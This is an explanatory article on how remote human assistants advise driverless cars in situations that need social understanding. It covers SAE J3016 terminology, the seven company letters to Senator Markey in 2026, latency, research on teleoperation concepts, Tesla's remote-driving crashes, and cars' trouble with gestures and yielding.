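# Remote human guidance for driverless cars in situations that need social understanding

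## What is remote assistance for a driverless car?

Remote assistance is help that a person in a distant office gives a driverless car when the car's software cannot interpret a scene. The person sends information or advice over a wireless network, and the software still does the driving. Operators of driverless taxis and trucks in the United States use remote assistance to keep their vehicles from getting stuck. Some scenes are hard because somebody in the road is signalling and the right move depends on what the signal means.

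Aurora's *Teleassist* (2019), a post by a developer of self-driving vehicles about a system it was then building, gives a hypothetical example. A traffic guard at a junction is waving vehicles towards an unexpected detour. A human driver would see the gesture, notice other cars following it and do the same. Aurora's software, in its early days, might not interpret the context correctly, so it stops the vehicle at the junction and waits. After a moment, the system alerts a person at a remote desk that a vehicle has halted mid-route. The person checks the camera feeds, sees the guard sending traffic down another street, and instructs the software to go that way. The software makes the turn when appropriate.

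The example is slightly dated, since Waymo's *Fleet response*, a 2024 post by Alphabet's driverless taxi company, lists a crossing guard directing traffic among the common scenarios that its cars can handle. Its example of a question for a human is which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site. The human and the software divide the work as they do in Aurora's scene.

### Who is doing the driving

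Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. Its two most important terms are the dynamic driving task and the automated driving system (ADS). The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time. An ADS is the hardware and software that can together perform that whole task on a sustained basis.

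J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Driverless taxis belong to Level 4, at which the ADS performs the entire driving task and handles its own failures within the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions may include particular streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day. Unlike at Level 3, nobody on board or elsewhere has to be ready to take over.

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. A Level 4 system has to reach it without human help, perhaps by pulling on to the shoulder. Stopping in the current lane can also satisfy the definition, though it may hold up the traffic behind. Because the car can always stop on its own, a remote assistant can in principle respond slowly, or not at all, without putting anyone in danger. If an ADS needed a remote person to take over the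 driving when something failed, SAE International would class it as Level 3. Outside tests cannot determine a system's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

### Four jobs that people confuse

The 2021 edition of J3016 was the first to define remote assistance and remote driving. The field needed these definitions because standards bodies, companies, researchers and legislators had no common scheme of terms, as Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues found the same year in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it for different things.

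Under J3016, a remote assistant provides information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the complete driving task throughout, even while it is receiving help. In one of the document's examples, a car comes upon unannounced roadworks and a person supplies a new path around them. In another, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

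Remote driving means that a person who is not at the car's controls performs part or all of the driving task in real time. The remote driver can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Distance doesn't matter, so under J3016, someone who stands next to a car and parks it by holding down a button on the key fob is a remote driver. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even if the ADS acts on the message, because the officer has only created a condition for the system to take into account. A remote assistant who explains what the officer wants plays much the same role.

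The line between remote assistance and driving is blurry because recognising and classifying objects and events is part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform alone. A person who identifies the bag, or works out that a guard's wave means "take the side street", has therefore done a small part of the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed this problem with object classification and found the standard unclear, but still grouped such systems with remote assistance. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European symposium, instead defines remote assistance as dealing with tactical functions, such as planning a manoeuvre, and not with operational ones, such as turning the wheel. That description seems more accurate, because somebody who proposes a route around roadworks helps to plan the manoeuvre, even if the ADS makes the final decision on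 whether and when to carry it out.

United Nations regulators have had the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace a statement that the working group had not agreed on definitions. The new text would cover cases in which the automated driving system (ADS) needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. Those two conditions seem to conflict, but together they are probably a fair account of what happens.

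In November 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry programme linked to SAE, described remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location, without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC 2023). It calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers". According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the consortium treats remote driving as safety-critical, but not remote assistance. A remote assistant has no duty to spot a danger and intervene. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes on automated vehicle safety, told the outlet that this leaves full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle.

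The consortium also separates remote assistance from two other jobs, remote monitoring and customer support, and from dispatching, which means sending cars to destinations.

| Job | What sets it off | What the person does | Who performs the driving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | A request from the ADS | Gives information or advice, such as a suggested path | The ADS |
| Remote driving | A person takes over the driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates, and can overrule the ADS | The remote driver, wholly or in part |
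| Remote monitoring | Nothing in particular; it runs alongside the trip | Watches the state of a car or fleet for problems | The ADS |
| Customer support | A passenger needs help | Talks to people, not to the vehicle's software | The ADS |

Monitoring is the job outsiders most easily mistake for remote assistance, since both bring to mind a room full of screens. SAE International makes a comparison, with Level 3 users in mind, that helps separate the two. A person can notice a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it. Most companies similarly describe their remote assistants as waiting for a car to send a request for help.

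Those accounts became more detailed in early 2026, after United States senator Edward Markey sent the companies questions about remote assistance. Seven replies are public, and their comparisons sometimes differ. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. He wrote that Waymo's staff answer a single request, typically within seconds, then return to a common pool, and do not watch any car continuously. Christopher Nalevanko, general counsel of the driverless taxi maker Zoox, wrote that the same team monitors the fleet and gives guidance, but plays no part in a car's decisions until a request arrives.

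Customer support differs from other remote work because it helps a person rather than the vehicle. One employee may do both jobs, as at Tesla, where remote assistants can also speak with riders who ask for help. BSI (2023), the British standards body's glossary, defines remote assistance as information or advice given to a vehicle, its occupants or other road users. Reassuring a nervous passenger can therefore count as remote assistance under the BSI definition, but not under J3016.

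Companies add to the confusion by using different job titles for workers who are all remote assistants under the SAE definition. Waymo has used both "fleet response agent" and "Remote Assistance agent", Zoox employs "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Motional has "Remote Vehicle Assistance agents". Samuel Wempe, replying for Motional, told the senator that the company does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but he described people who approve a car's plan or suggest another path.

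The word "autonomous" is also disputed. SAE International advises against it, partly because a system that depends on outside parties for important functions is cooperative rather than autonomous. Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous. The disagreement is over what counts as depending on outside parties. McNamara argued that the cars can find a place to pull over if the connection fails, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person has answered. On this view, the car may need a person to get out of an awkward spot quickly, but never to stay safe. That is a reasonable reply to concerns about lost connections, but it doesn't address what happens when the connection works and the advice is bad.

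### From Mars rovers to robotaxis

Engineers were planning how to help stuck cars before they had agreed on the name "remote assistance". Nissan was one of the first carmakers to discuss the problem in public. The Las Vegas Sun reported in March 2018 that Nissan's proposal, Seamless Autonomous Mobility, drew partly on the technology NASA uses to operate its Mars rovers. Maarten Sierhuis, who directed Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, explained that a person would direct the car by drawing a new route on a screen. Remote assistants today suggest paths in much the same way.

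Others preferred remote driving. A start-up called Phantom Auto showed reporters a Lincoln with nobody inside moving through a line of taxis in the Las Vegas rain while an engineer in Mountain View, California, steered it with a video-game wheel and pedals. Waymo was already using remote specialists to assist its cars rather than drive them. When the ADS could not reliably interpret new cones or a police barricade, it could request that a specialist confirm what it was sensing, and it then determined how to proceed itself. This avoided the risk that latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and person, would leave someone steering from outdated images.

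Kathy Winter, who ran Intel's autonomous driving group, told the Las Vegas Sun that her team wanted to make sure a vehicle never got into a situation where it would need remote help. But Tim Kentley-Klay, then chief executive of Zoox, told a Senate hearing in January 2018 that companies would need command centres staffed by people to support both the vehicles and the customers.

Regulation favored Kentley-Klay's position. From April 2018, California allowed companies to test cars without a safety driver on board if someone could operate the car remotely. By that December, most of the large developers were testing or planning some form of remote help, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans*, which named GM's Cruise, Toyota, Zoox and Nissan alongside Waymo. The article described all of this as remote control, and its editors later amended it to clarify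 how Waymo's cars interact with people. Drivers at Starsky Robotics, a trucking start-up, did control vehicles remotely, steering trucks between the depot and the highway from an office.

A year later, Aurora argued against that approach. It said that a video link can lag or drop out, that a remote driver sees less than one in the cab and cannot feel the vehicle move, and that long hours of driving reduce attention in both settings. These problems affect remote advice less, because the onboard software still controls the vehicle from moment to moment. The industry now largely agrees.

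### Who uses it now

All seven companies that answered Markey in February and March 2026 use remote assistance: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Only Tesla also reported using remote driving, as a last resort at very low speed. Its driverless taxis have carried passengers in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Aurora uses remote assistance for driverless trucks, with staff in Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas. Nuro, which operates in California, Texas and Nevada, reported more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads.

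Waymo gave the largest figures. According to McNamara, it had more than 3,000 vehicles in six American cities in February 2026. They made over 400,000 paid trips and covered more than four million miles a week with no human driver.

Rules for remote assistance have come after companies put their fleets on the road. In August 2026 the industry consortium issued a second best-practice document, AVSC (2026), on how companies should train and assess the people who advise the cars.

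## How does guidance pass between the car and the person?

The car usually sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and replies. In Waymo's example, the question is which lane an odd arrangement of cones closes. The ADS then decides what to do with the reply.

### One request from start to finish

The exchange begins when the ADS sends a request. McNamara told Senator Markey that Waymo's ADS contacts a remote assistant when more context might help, even if it could proceed with confidence. Motional's cars usually stop first. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, an article on how its cars work with remote staff, a car stops when its software cannot determine what is safe or legal, and the remote team starts helping if the car does not move again. Sometimes the ADS has found a way forward, but taking it would break a traffic rule, such as the one against crossing a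 lane divider.

Software then finds a person to answer the request. Waymo's system matches each request with an available remote assistant who has passed a certification test for that type of request, and it locks the tools the assistant has not qualified to use. In the simplest requests, the assistant checks whether the cabin is empty or clean, while in harder ones the assistant provides a path around an obstacle. Tesla's remote assistants watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car until the company's software assigns it to them.

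Waymo now shows the assistant live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the ADS has detected. By comparing the two, the assistant can see whether the ADS missed the cones or detected them but failed to interpret them. The assistant can also rewind the video, which should help if somebody in the road made a gesture before the feed opened. Zoox's tool also includes the sounds the ADS detects and its next planned action. Researchers have tested how well people judge a street through such a screen.

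When the advice arrives, the ADS compares it with what its sensors detect at that moment. It can then act, wait or refuse. In a Waymo video that McNamara cited, the car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then merges back on to the road when the assistant proposes it. Motional's ADS checks again just before moving, since a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb while the assistant was drawing a path. If so, the car and the assistant look for another solution. May Mobility's system also blocks commands that have expired.

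If nothing the assistant can offer gets the car moving, Waymo or Motional can send somebody out to it.

The ADS keeps driving while the request is open, and Waymo said in both 2024 and 2026 that its software usually finds a solution before a person answers. This is plausible because streets change, and a van that was blocking the lane may drive off. But the claim is hard to assess without numbers. Software that sends a request at the slightest doubt will resolve most of its requests itself, so a high share may mean only that Waymo has set the threshold low. It would be more useful to know how often a person's answer changes what a car does. Senator Edward J. Markey asked for that figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the seven replies, states that every company refused to disclose how often its remote assistants step in.

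### How much the person decides

In the simplest case, the remote assistant only supplies a fact, such as which lane the cones close. Marking a lane as closed goes slightly further, because the ADS then has to plan around the closure. Waymo describes this as an indirect influence on the car's path. Its remote assistants can also directly ask the car to use a particular lane.

A remote assistant can also approve a plan that the ADS has worked out but may not carry out on its own. May Mobility's remote assistants, for instance, can approve driving choices that take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. If the ADS has several plans, the assistant chooses among them. Obinna Asinugo, who leads development of Motional's remote assistance product, said that a stopped car has usually generated several options and that the software needs a person to confirm the best one.

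A path suggestion specifies more of what the car does than other kinds of guidance. In Wempe's example, the assistant suggests two lane changes in a row in a congested pick-up area, so that the car can go through an outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. Waymo keeps path suggestions for its most complex scenarios. One of its illustrations shows a remote assistant guiding a car on a narrow, blocked street to make more room for a truck, using a private driveway that the ADS would not normally use. Motional's ADS, however, rejects any path that mounts a kerb or cuts across a parking lot.

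This order reflects how much of the planning the person takes over, but not how much is at stake. Suppose a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, and the ADS sends a request about what the gesture means. The answer "He wants you to go" only states a fact, but it determines whether the car enters the junction. The ADS can check a drawn path for cyclists and kerbs, but it cannot easily check a person's reading of a gesture it has just failed to interpret. Markey's staff had doubts about the onboard check, and cited a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

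### Research concepts for the same job

Academic engineers have sorted these arrangements into named concepts. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, compared six of them at the Technical University of Munich. Three are kinds of remote assistance:

- **Perception modification.** The person corrects the car's picture of its surroundings, for example by deleting an object that is not there. A factual answer or a lane closure works in roughly this way.
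- **Collaborative planning.** The ADS generates possible paths and the person chooses one.
- **Waypoint guidance.** The person sets points for the car to follow. The ADS checks the route and works out the exact steering and speed.

The other three are kinds of remote driving. In direct control, the person uses a steering wheel and pedals. Shared control adds software that overrides any command that would cause a collision. In trajectory guidance, the person sets the car's path in advance and the car follows it.

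Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023) built a version of collaborative planning in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*. They note that a stuck car often has a way out that its rules forbid. A human driver would get past a blocked lane by crossing a solid line or using a strip of parking spaces, but a driverless car has to stay within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. Their software temporarily widens that domain, searches for routes through the wider area, and shows the person which exception each route requires.

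The search gives every stretch of road a cost:

cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference

The preference score is higher for places where the designers consider it more acceptable for the car to drive, and the two weights set the relative importance of distance and preference. A longer route along a bus lane may therefore rank above a shorter one over a pavement. The software keeps up to three of the best-ranked routes, because a longer list might overwhelm the person, and turns them into paths that a car can physically follow. The person sees these paths in a 3D scene, with the best-ranked in green, and can switch to another with the keyboard. The ADS then checks the choice, and the process starts again if the choice is no longer valid.

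In the simulation, bus lanes ranked highest, followed by parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and finally crossing a solid line. The software would apparently route a car along a pavement before letting it cross a solid line. Few drivers would make the same choice, which is a good argument for leaving the decision to a person. Under this scheme, the person is also responsible for whether the exception is legal, while the car remains responsible for driving and safety.

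In waypoint guidance, a person draws a path for the car. Majstorović and Diermeyer said Zoox, Cruise and Motional had demonstrated this on public roads, but objected that the person often cannot see which of the car's normal limits the path would breach. They preferred collaborative planning, in which the car proposes options and the person approves one. Motional has more recently described a combination of the two, in which its remote assistants can approve one of the car's options or draw a different path.

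Brecht and colleagues wanted to know which concepts a fleet would need. They showed eight specialists five simulated scenes in which an automated car gets stuck, and asked them to rate each concept for speed, network robustness, mental demand on the person, the risk from a mistaken input, and how well the person could control the outcome. The specialists then ranked the concepts for each scene, with 1 as the best:

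| Scene | Perception modification | Collaborative planning | Waypoint guidance | Shared control | Direct control | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather makes the car detect an object that is not there | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cones mark out new lanes at unmapped roadworks | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The car keeps giving way to a badly parked vehicle at a junction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
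| A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane beside a solid line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| The car must turn left through a gap in busy oncoming traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Remote assistance did best when the problem was static and easy to see. Perception modification ranked best on speed, network robustness and mental demand, while collaborative planning carried the least risk if the person made a mistake. The specialists thought that low human involvement left less room for error. Perception modification ranked only third on this risk, perhaps because the onboard check can't catch a real object that the person has deleted.

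For the left turn, half of the specialists thought that perception modification could not solve the problem at all, since the car had already perceived the scene correctly. Brecht and colleagues concluded that remote driving works better when the problem keeps changing or when the car has to negotiate with other people on the road. Shared control finished first in the overall ranking because it suited so many situations. It came last in the scene with the imaginary object because its collision-prevention software would also stop the car from driving through something that does not exist. Brecht and colleagues recommended that fleets have shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification.

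This is awkward for companies that use only remote assistance, because much of the social side of driving is negotiating with other people. But the evidence is thin. The specialists judged diagrams and videos, and nobody tried the concepts on a working system. Three of the eight worked for companies that offered teleoperation, and none managed a fleet. A company can also have the car wait for a larger gap at a difficult left turn, though this delays the drivers behind. The study supports the view that advice is poorly suited to negotiation, but not that remote driving would be safer.

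### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The companies' letters of February and March 2026, together with the answers that they later gave Markey's staff, allow a rough comparison.

| Company | What a remote assistant can do | Can a person move the car directly? | Latency | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
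| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Not described |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not described |
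| Waymo | Answer questions, mark lane closures, suggest paths | Only through a 2 mph prompt | Medians of 150 ms (US) and 250 ms (abroad) | Looks for a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | Worst case 333 ms | Can pull over without help |

The delay figures are not strictly comparable. Waymo gave medians, Zoox gave a worst case, and only Motional gave separate figures for each direction. Nuro mentioned a total delay of a few hundred milliseconds in its letter, and later told Markey's staff that the one-way delay was 200 milliseconds.

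Six of the seven companies' letters state that the ADS can reject advice it finds unsafe. Markey's staff counted all seven companies as making that promise, but Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, wrote instead that remote actions take place within a validated "safety envelope". This limits speed and acceleration, and checks the connection quality and the health of the car's systems before the car accepts a command. Those limits apply to how the car moves and do not amount to a promise that the ADS will assess each piece of advice on its merits.

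### When a person can move the car

Only Tesla lets a remote worker take direct control, as a last resort. The worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and if the ADS grants access, the car will not exceed 10 mph. Another part of the letter gives a stricter limit, with direct control beginning only when the car is stopped. Direct control is meant to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

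Crash reports have since shown direct control in use. In May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relayed TechCrunch's finding that two crashes in Austin had happened while remote workers were driving. The details came from newly unredacted reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. By October the count had risen to five, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek:

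- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move on. A remote driver accelerated, turned left, and went over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, also in Austin, a car under remote control hit a construction barrier at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a car hit a tree stump in Houston.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer.
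- The same month, a car in an Austin alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

Both August reports listed only property damage. Tesla does not disclose how often its workers take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from the five crashes. Direct control is also meant for tight spots, where any driver is more likely to scrape something. Even so, the 10 mph cap that Steakley described does little to prevent crashes, though it makes them less violent. Two of the cars hit fixed objects at close to that speed.

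Waymo's exception is much narrower. It is a tool for cars that stop in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of Waymo's event response team can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this US-based team could move a stopped vehicle. McNamara wrote in February that nobody had used the tool outside training. UA.News repeated this in October and mentioned no later use.

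Waymo does not count the prompt as remote driving. That is debatable, because a person decides when the car moves and in which direction, though the tool offers very few choices. The prompt is closer to the short forward and reverse nudges that Tesla lists among its ordinary remote commands than to Tesla's direct control.

### Delay, distance and lost connections

Latency leaves out the time a person needs to look, think and respond, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. A car at 25 mph covers 11.2 metres per second, so:

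- in 150 milliseconds, Waymo's median for its American centres, it travels 1.7 metres;
- in 250 milliseconds, the median for its staff abroad, it travels 2.8 metres;
- in ten seconds, a plausible time for somebody to study a confusing scene and answer, it travels about 112 metres.

Nearly all of the delay comes from the person. Waymo's public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) fairly describes its connection as being as fast as the blink of an eye, but the connection is the fastest part of the exchange. The full wait at Waymo averages a matter of seconds. Motional aims for the same, but acknowledges that a particularly tricky scene may keep a car stopped for a minute.

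This is why advice suits a car that has stopped or is crawling. Waiting delays the car, but it won't reach the hazard before the answer arrives. Remote assistance cannot prevent a collision, because when a child steps off the kerb a few metres ahead, there is no time to ask a person for help. McNamara wrote that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, which is the job of the ADS. Even after a crash, when an alert should reach a Waymo remote assistant in about 100 milliseconds, the ADS is supposed to pull over whether or not anybody confirms what happened.

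Remote driving is more demanding because both the video and the driver's commands are delayed. The driver sees an old picture, and each command then takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres between the moment the camera records and the moment the car could respond, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 2 mph, it travels about 27 centimetres.

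Markey's staff viewed the figures more critically, writing that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. They criticised Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, whose signals take two-thirds longer to arrive, and cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. But they acknowledged that no research or federal standard had set a comparable limit for remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues also noted that J3016 has no real-time requirement for remote assistance. A car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds a signal takes from the Philippines. That delay is short compared with the time a person spends thinking, so a car that needed an answer within milliseconds would be in trouble wherever the assistant was.

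Delay can still make advice out of date. Nalevanko assured the senator that even if a remote assistant were working from stale pictures or sound, a Zoox car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. This is easy to believe if a van has pulled into the path, but less convincing if a police officer who was waving cars forward has just raised a palm to stop them. The ADS would have to notice and understand the new gesture, after requesting help because it could not interpret the first one. Here too, the main risk comes from the seconds the assistant spends thinking, because the officer can change the signal in that time.

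The connection can also fail altogether. Interiano wrote that the safety of an Aurora truck should not depend on whether a remote assistant responds, regardless of why one might not. Motional brings a car to a safe state whenever it loses connectivity, partly to keep track of its fleet. If an entire Waymo centre goes down, the system moves its work to another.

Markey's staff saw these plans as an admission that the cars depend on remote assistants, since a car that loses its connection may have to stop working until the connection returns. The staff have a point about service, but the companies have the better argument on safety, provided that the car can reach a good place to stop. The staff questioned that assumption too. A car boxed in at a junction may have to stay there until somebody arrives to move it. Tesla allows direct control to avoid that kind of wait, but direct control also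 needs a working connection.

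## Which street situations call for social understanding?

A situation calls for social understanding when a remote assistant has to work out what people on the road intend, signal and expect, and which rule or exception applies as a result. For example, if a police officer seems to be waving a driverless car through a red light, the assistant has to judge what the officer wants and whether drivers have to obey. By contrast, telling whether a bag in the car's lane is empty only requires recognising the bag.

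The table sorts the situations by the judgement they need. The last column is a rough estimate of how long an answer stays true, which matters because a remote assistant usually takes seconds to give one.

| Situation | What somebody has to judge | Example | How long the answer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs traffic | Whether this person can override the signs, and what the gesture means | An officer waves cars through a red light | Seconds to minutes |
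| Sensible driving breaks a formal rule | Whether an exception is acceptable here | A van has double-parked beside a solid line | Minutes |
| Road users negotiate | Who is letting whom go first | Two cars reach a four-way stop together | A second or two |
| The scene changes the rules | What kind of event this is | An emergency cordon or a funeral procession | Minutes to hours |
| People block, test or harass the car | What they want, and whether they will move | A crowd surrounds the car | Unpredictable |
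| Something physical is in the way | What the object is, and where there is room to pass | Debris or a fallen tree | Minutes to hours |
| Routine check | What state the cabin is in | A passenger may have left litter | Until somebody gets in |

### Requests that are mostly physical

Motional lists fallen trees, burst water lines and blowing construction debris among the things that disrupt ordinary driving, and a blocked sensor among the reasons its cars stop. In these situations, nobody is trying to communicate with the car. Unusual static obstacles once made up most of Motional's requests for remote assistance, but they no longer do. Waymo's cabin checks are even simpler, though Motional's remote assistants could not do them because they have no access to the cameras inside the car.

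An odd layout of cones is mostly a physical problem, but it also calls for social understanding. A road crew put the cones there to tell drivers something, and the person guiding the car remotely has to work out what the crew intended. Sometimes a cone is just misplaced. *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who study videos of self-driving cars, mentions a car that halted because somebody had left a traffic cone slightly out of place, which a human driver would have recognised as a mistake and driven past.

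### When a person overrides the signs

When an officer is directing traffic at a junction, a driver has to follow the officer and ignore the lights. Driverless software must work out whether the person has authority, whether the gesture is for this car or the one behind it, what the gesture means, and when the instruction ends. Authority matters because a police officer, a road worker and a helpful passer-by can all make the same wave, but a driver who follows the passer-by through a red light has broken the law.

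According to The Conversation, one reason this is hard is that driving software sorts what its sensors detect into abstract categories such as cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Every human-shaped object becomes a pedestrian, so the software loses the differences a human driver would use, such as whether somebody is marching in a demonstration or running for a bus. Developers can add a category for crossing guards, which would help with a guard in a bright vest, but not with a builder in ordinary clothes who steps into the road to hold up traffic while a lorry reverses. This description fits software built around labelled objects better than newer systems that learn to drive from recorded examples.

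Waymo's claim that its cars can handle crossing guards is believable, because guards tend to stand at the same crossings at the same times of day and dress to be seen. An officer at a crash scene may have none of those advantages, so the claim doesn't establish how well the cars respond to police. The cars can also have other problems on school streets, as the stopped school bus in Austin showed.

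The letters to Markey contain slightly more concrete examples than Aurora's hypothetical traffic guard. Interiano cited an unusual road closure as a case where an Aurora truck would benefit from human judgement, and Wempe's example of the pick-up area also involved atypical traffic controls. Temporary traffic control therefore still leads to requests, though neither company specified whether a person was directing traffic.

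### When sensible driving breaks a rule

A driver behind a stopped van has to decide whether it is parked or queueing in traffic. Open rear doors and a courier walking away with a parcel may suggest that it is parked. The driver then has to decide whether it is acceptable to cross a solid line to pass the van, which they can't work out from the rule alone.

Motional says that a path crossing a lane divider is a reason for its cars to stop and get human guidance, but also that the cars refuse any suggested manoeuvre that breaks driving rules. If both statements were strictly true, a remote assistant could never get the car past the divider. Motional may be distinguishing between rules that drivers break with good reason and rules that a robotaxi should never break, such as the one against mounting a kerb. Human drivers make a similar distinction by knowing which exceptions other people will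 accept.

In Waymo's example, a car used a private driveway to make room for a truck. Judging whether that is acceptable takes the same kind of knowledge. Most residents would tolerate a car in their driveway for a few seconds if it cleared the street, but they would probably object if the car waited there for its next passenger. A map can show that the driveway is private, but not how much use of it the owner will accept.

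Companies also have to consider how the public reacts when a driverless car makes an exception to a traffic rule. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes complaints about cars that ran red lights and stop signs, stopped where only buses may stop, or signalled one way and went the other. Some of these were errors, but a bystander usually cannot tell an error from a deliberate exception, and the complaints suggest that people tend not to assume a driverless car had a good reason.

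Drivers expect each other to follow customs as well as laws. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two Waymo cars that changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane San Francisco tunnel that September. Sophia Yen, who was driving behind them, said she had never seen anyone switch lanes there, and compared the driving to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver. The move surprised her because local drivers don't do it, and she did not object that it was illegal.

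### Negotiating who goes first

Where no light or sign decides who goes first, drivers and pedestrians have to settle it between themselves, usually within a second or two. Some of the most detailed public evidence of how self-driving cars handle this comes from passengers' videos. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting problem*, analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars. They used YouTube because companies keep their cars' road performance secret, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They examined individual sequences in depth instead of making a broad survey. They found that the main difficulty was yielding, because the cars could not consistently tell when to stop or when somebody else was stopping for them.

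One of the sequences takes place on a residential street in the United States:

1. A family of four stands at the kerb. There is no pedestrian crossing, but they want to get to the other side.
2. A self-driving car approaches and slows down.
3. The two adults wave to the car to drive on.
4. The car stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds.
5. The family starts to cross.
6. The car starts moving again, and the family jumps back on to the pavement.
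7. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Most of the car's moves would have been reasonable in isolation, such as slowing down near people at the kerb and stopping if they may step out. The problem was their order. The adults apparently took the slowing as an offer to let them cross and turned it down. When the car stopped anyway, it seemed to be repeating the offer, and after 11 seconds the family accepted. The car then withdrew the offer while they were in the road.

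Barry Brown, one of the study's three authors, concluded that the car did not understand the family's signals. The video cannot confirm this, because it shows how the car moved and not what the software detected. The software may have missed the wave, registered it but had no rule for using it, or waited for a set time before trying to move. The result for the family was the same in each case, but to fix the fault, engineers would need to know which of these happened.

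The researchers have since described how people negotiate through movement. The Conversation lists five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, or show that they are in a hurry. People will also read a driverless car's speed and stops as messages, whether or not its designers planned for this.

Later fieldwork found similar problems. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes a project in which Brown filmed self-driving cars in the United States, while Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode driverless shuttle buses for long periods and recorded them from several angles. The researchers searched the footage for encounters that went wrong and annotated them in detail. Brown saw self-driving cars stop at four-way intersections and wait a very long time before going.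 Sometimes a car finally moved at the same moment as another driver and then stopped again, so the other driver could not tell whether it was going.

Pelikan argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a car stops because its software is uncertain, the people around it still read meaning into the stop and will act on it. If they make room, she thinks the car should be able to accelerate quickly to take the opportunity.

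Her point helps explain why advice did badly in the Munich study when a car had to turn through busy traffic. The gap has usually closed before a remote assistant answers, so the ADS has to do this negotiating itself. A remote assistant can help if the car has not got through and is still waiting.

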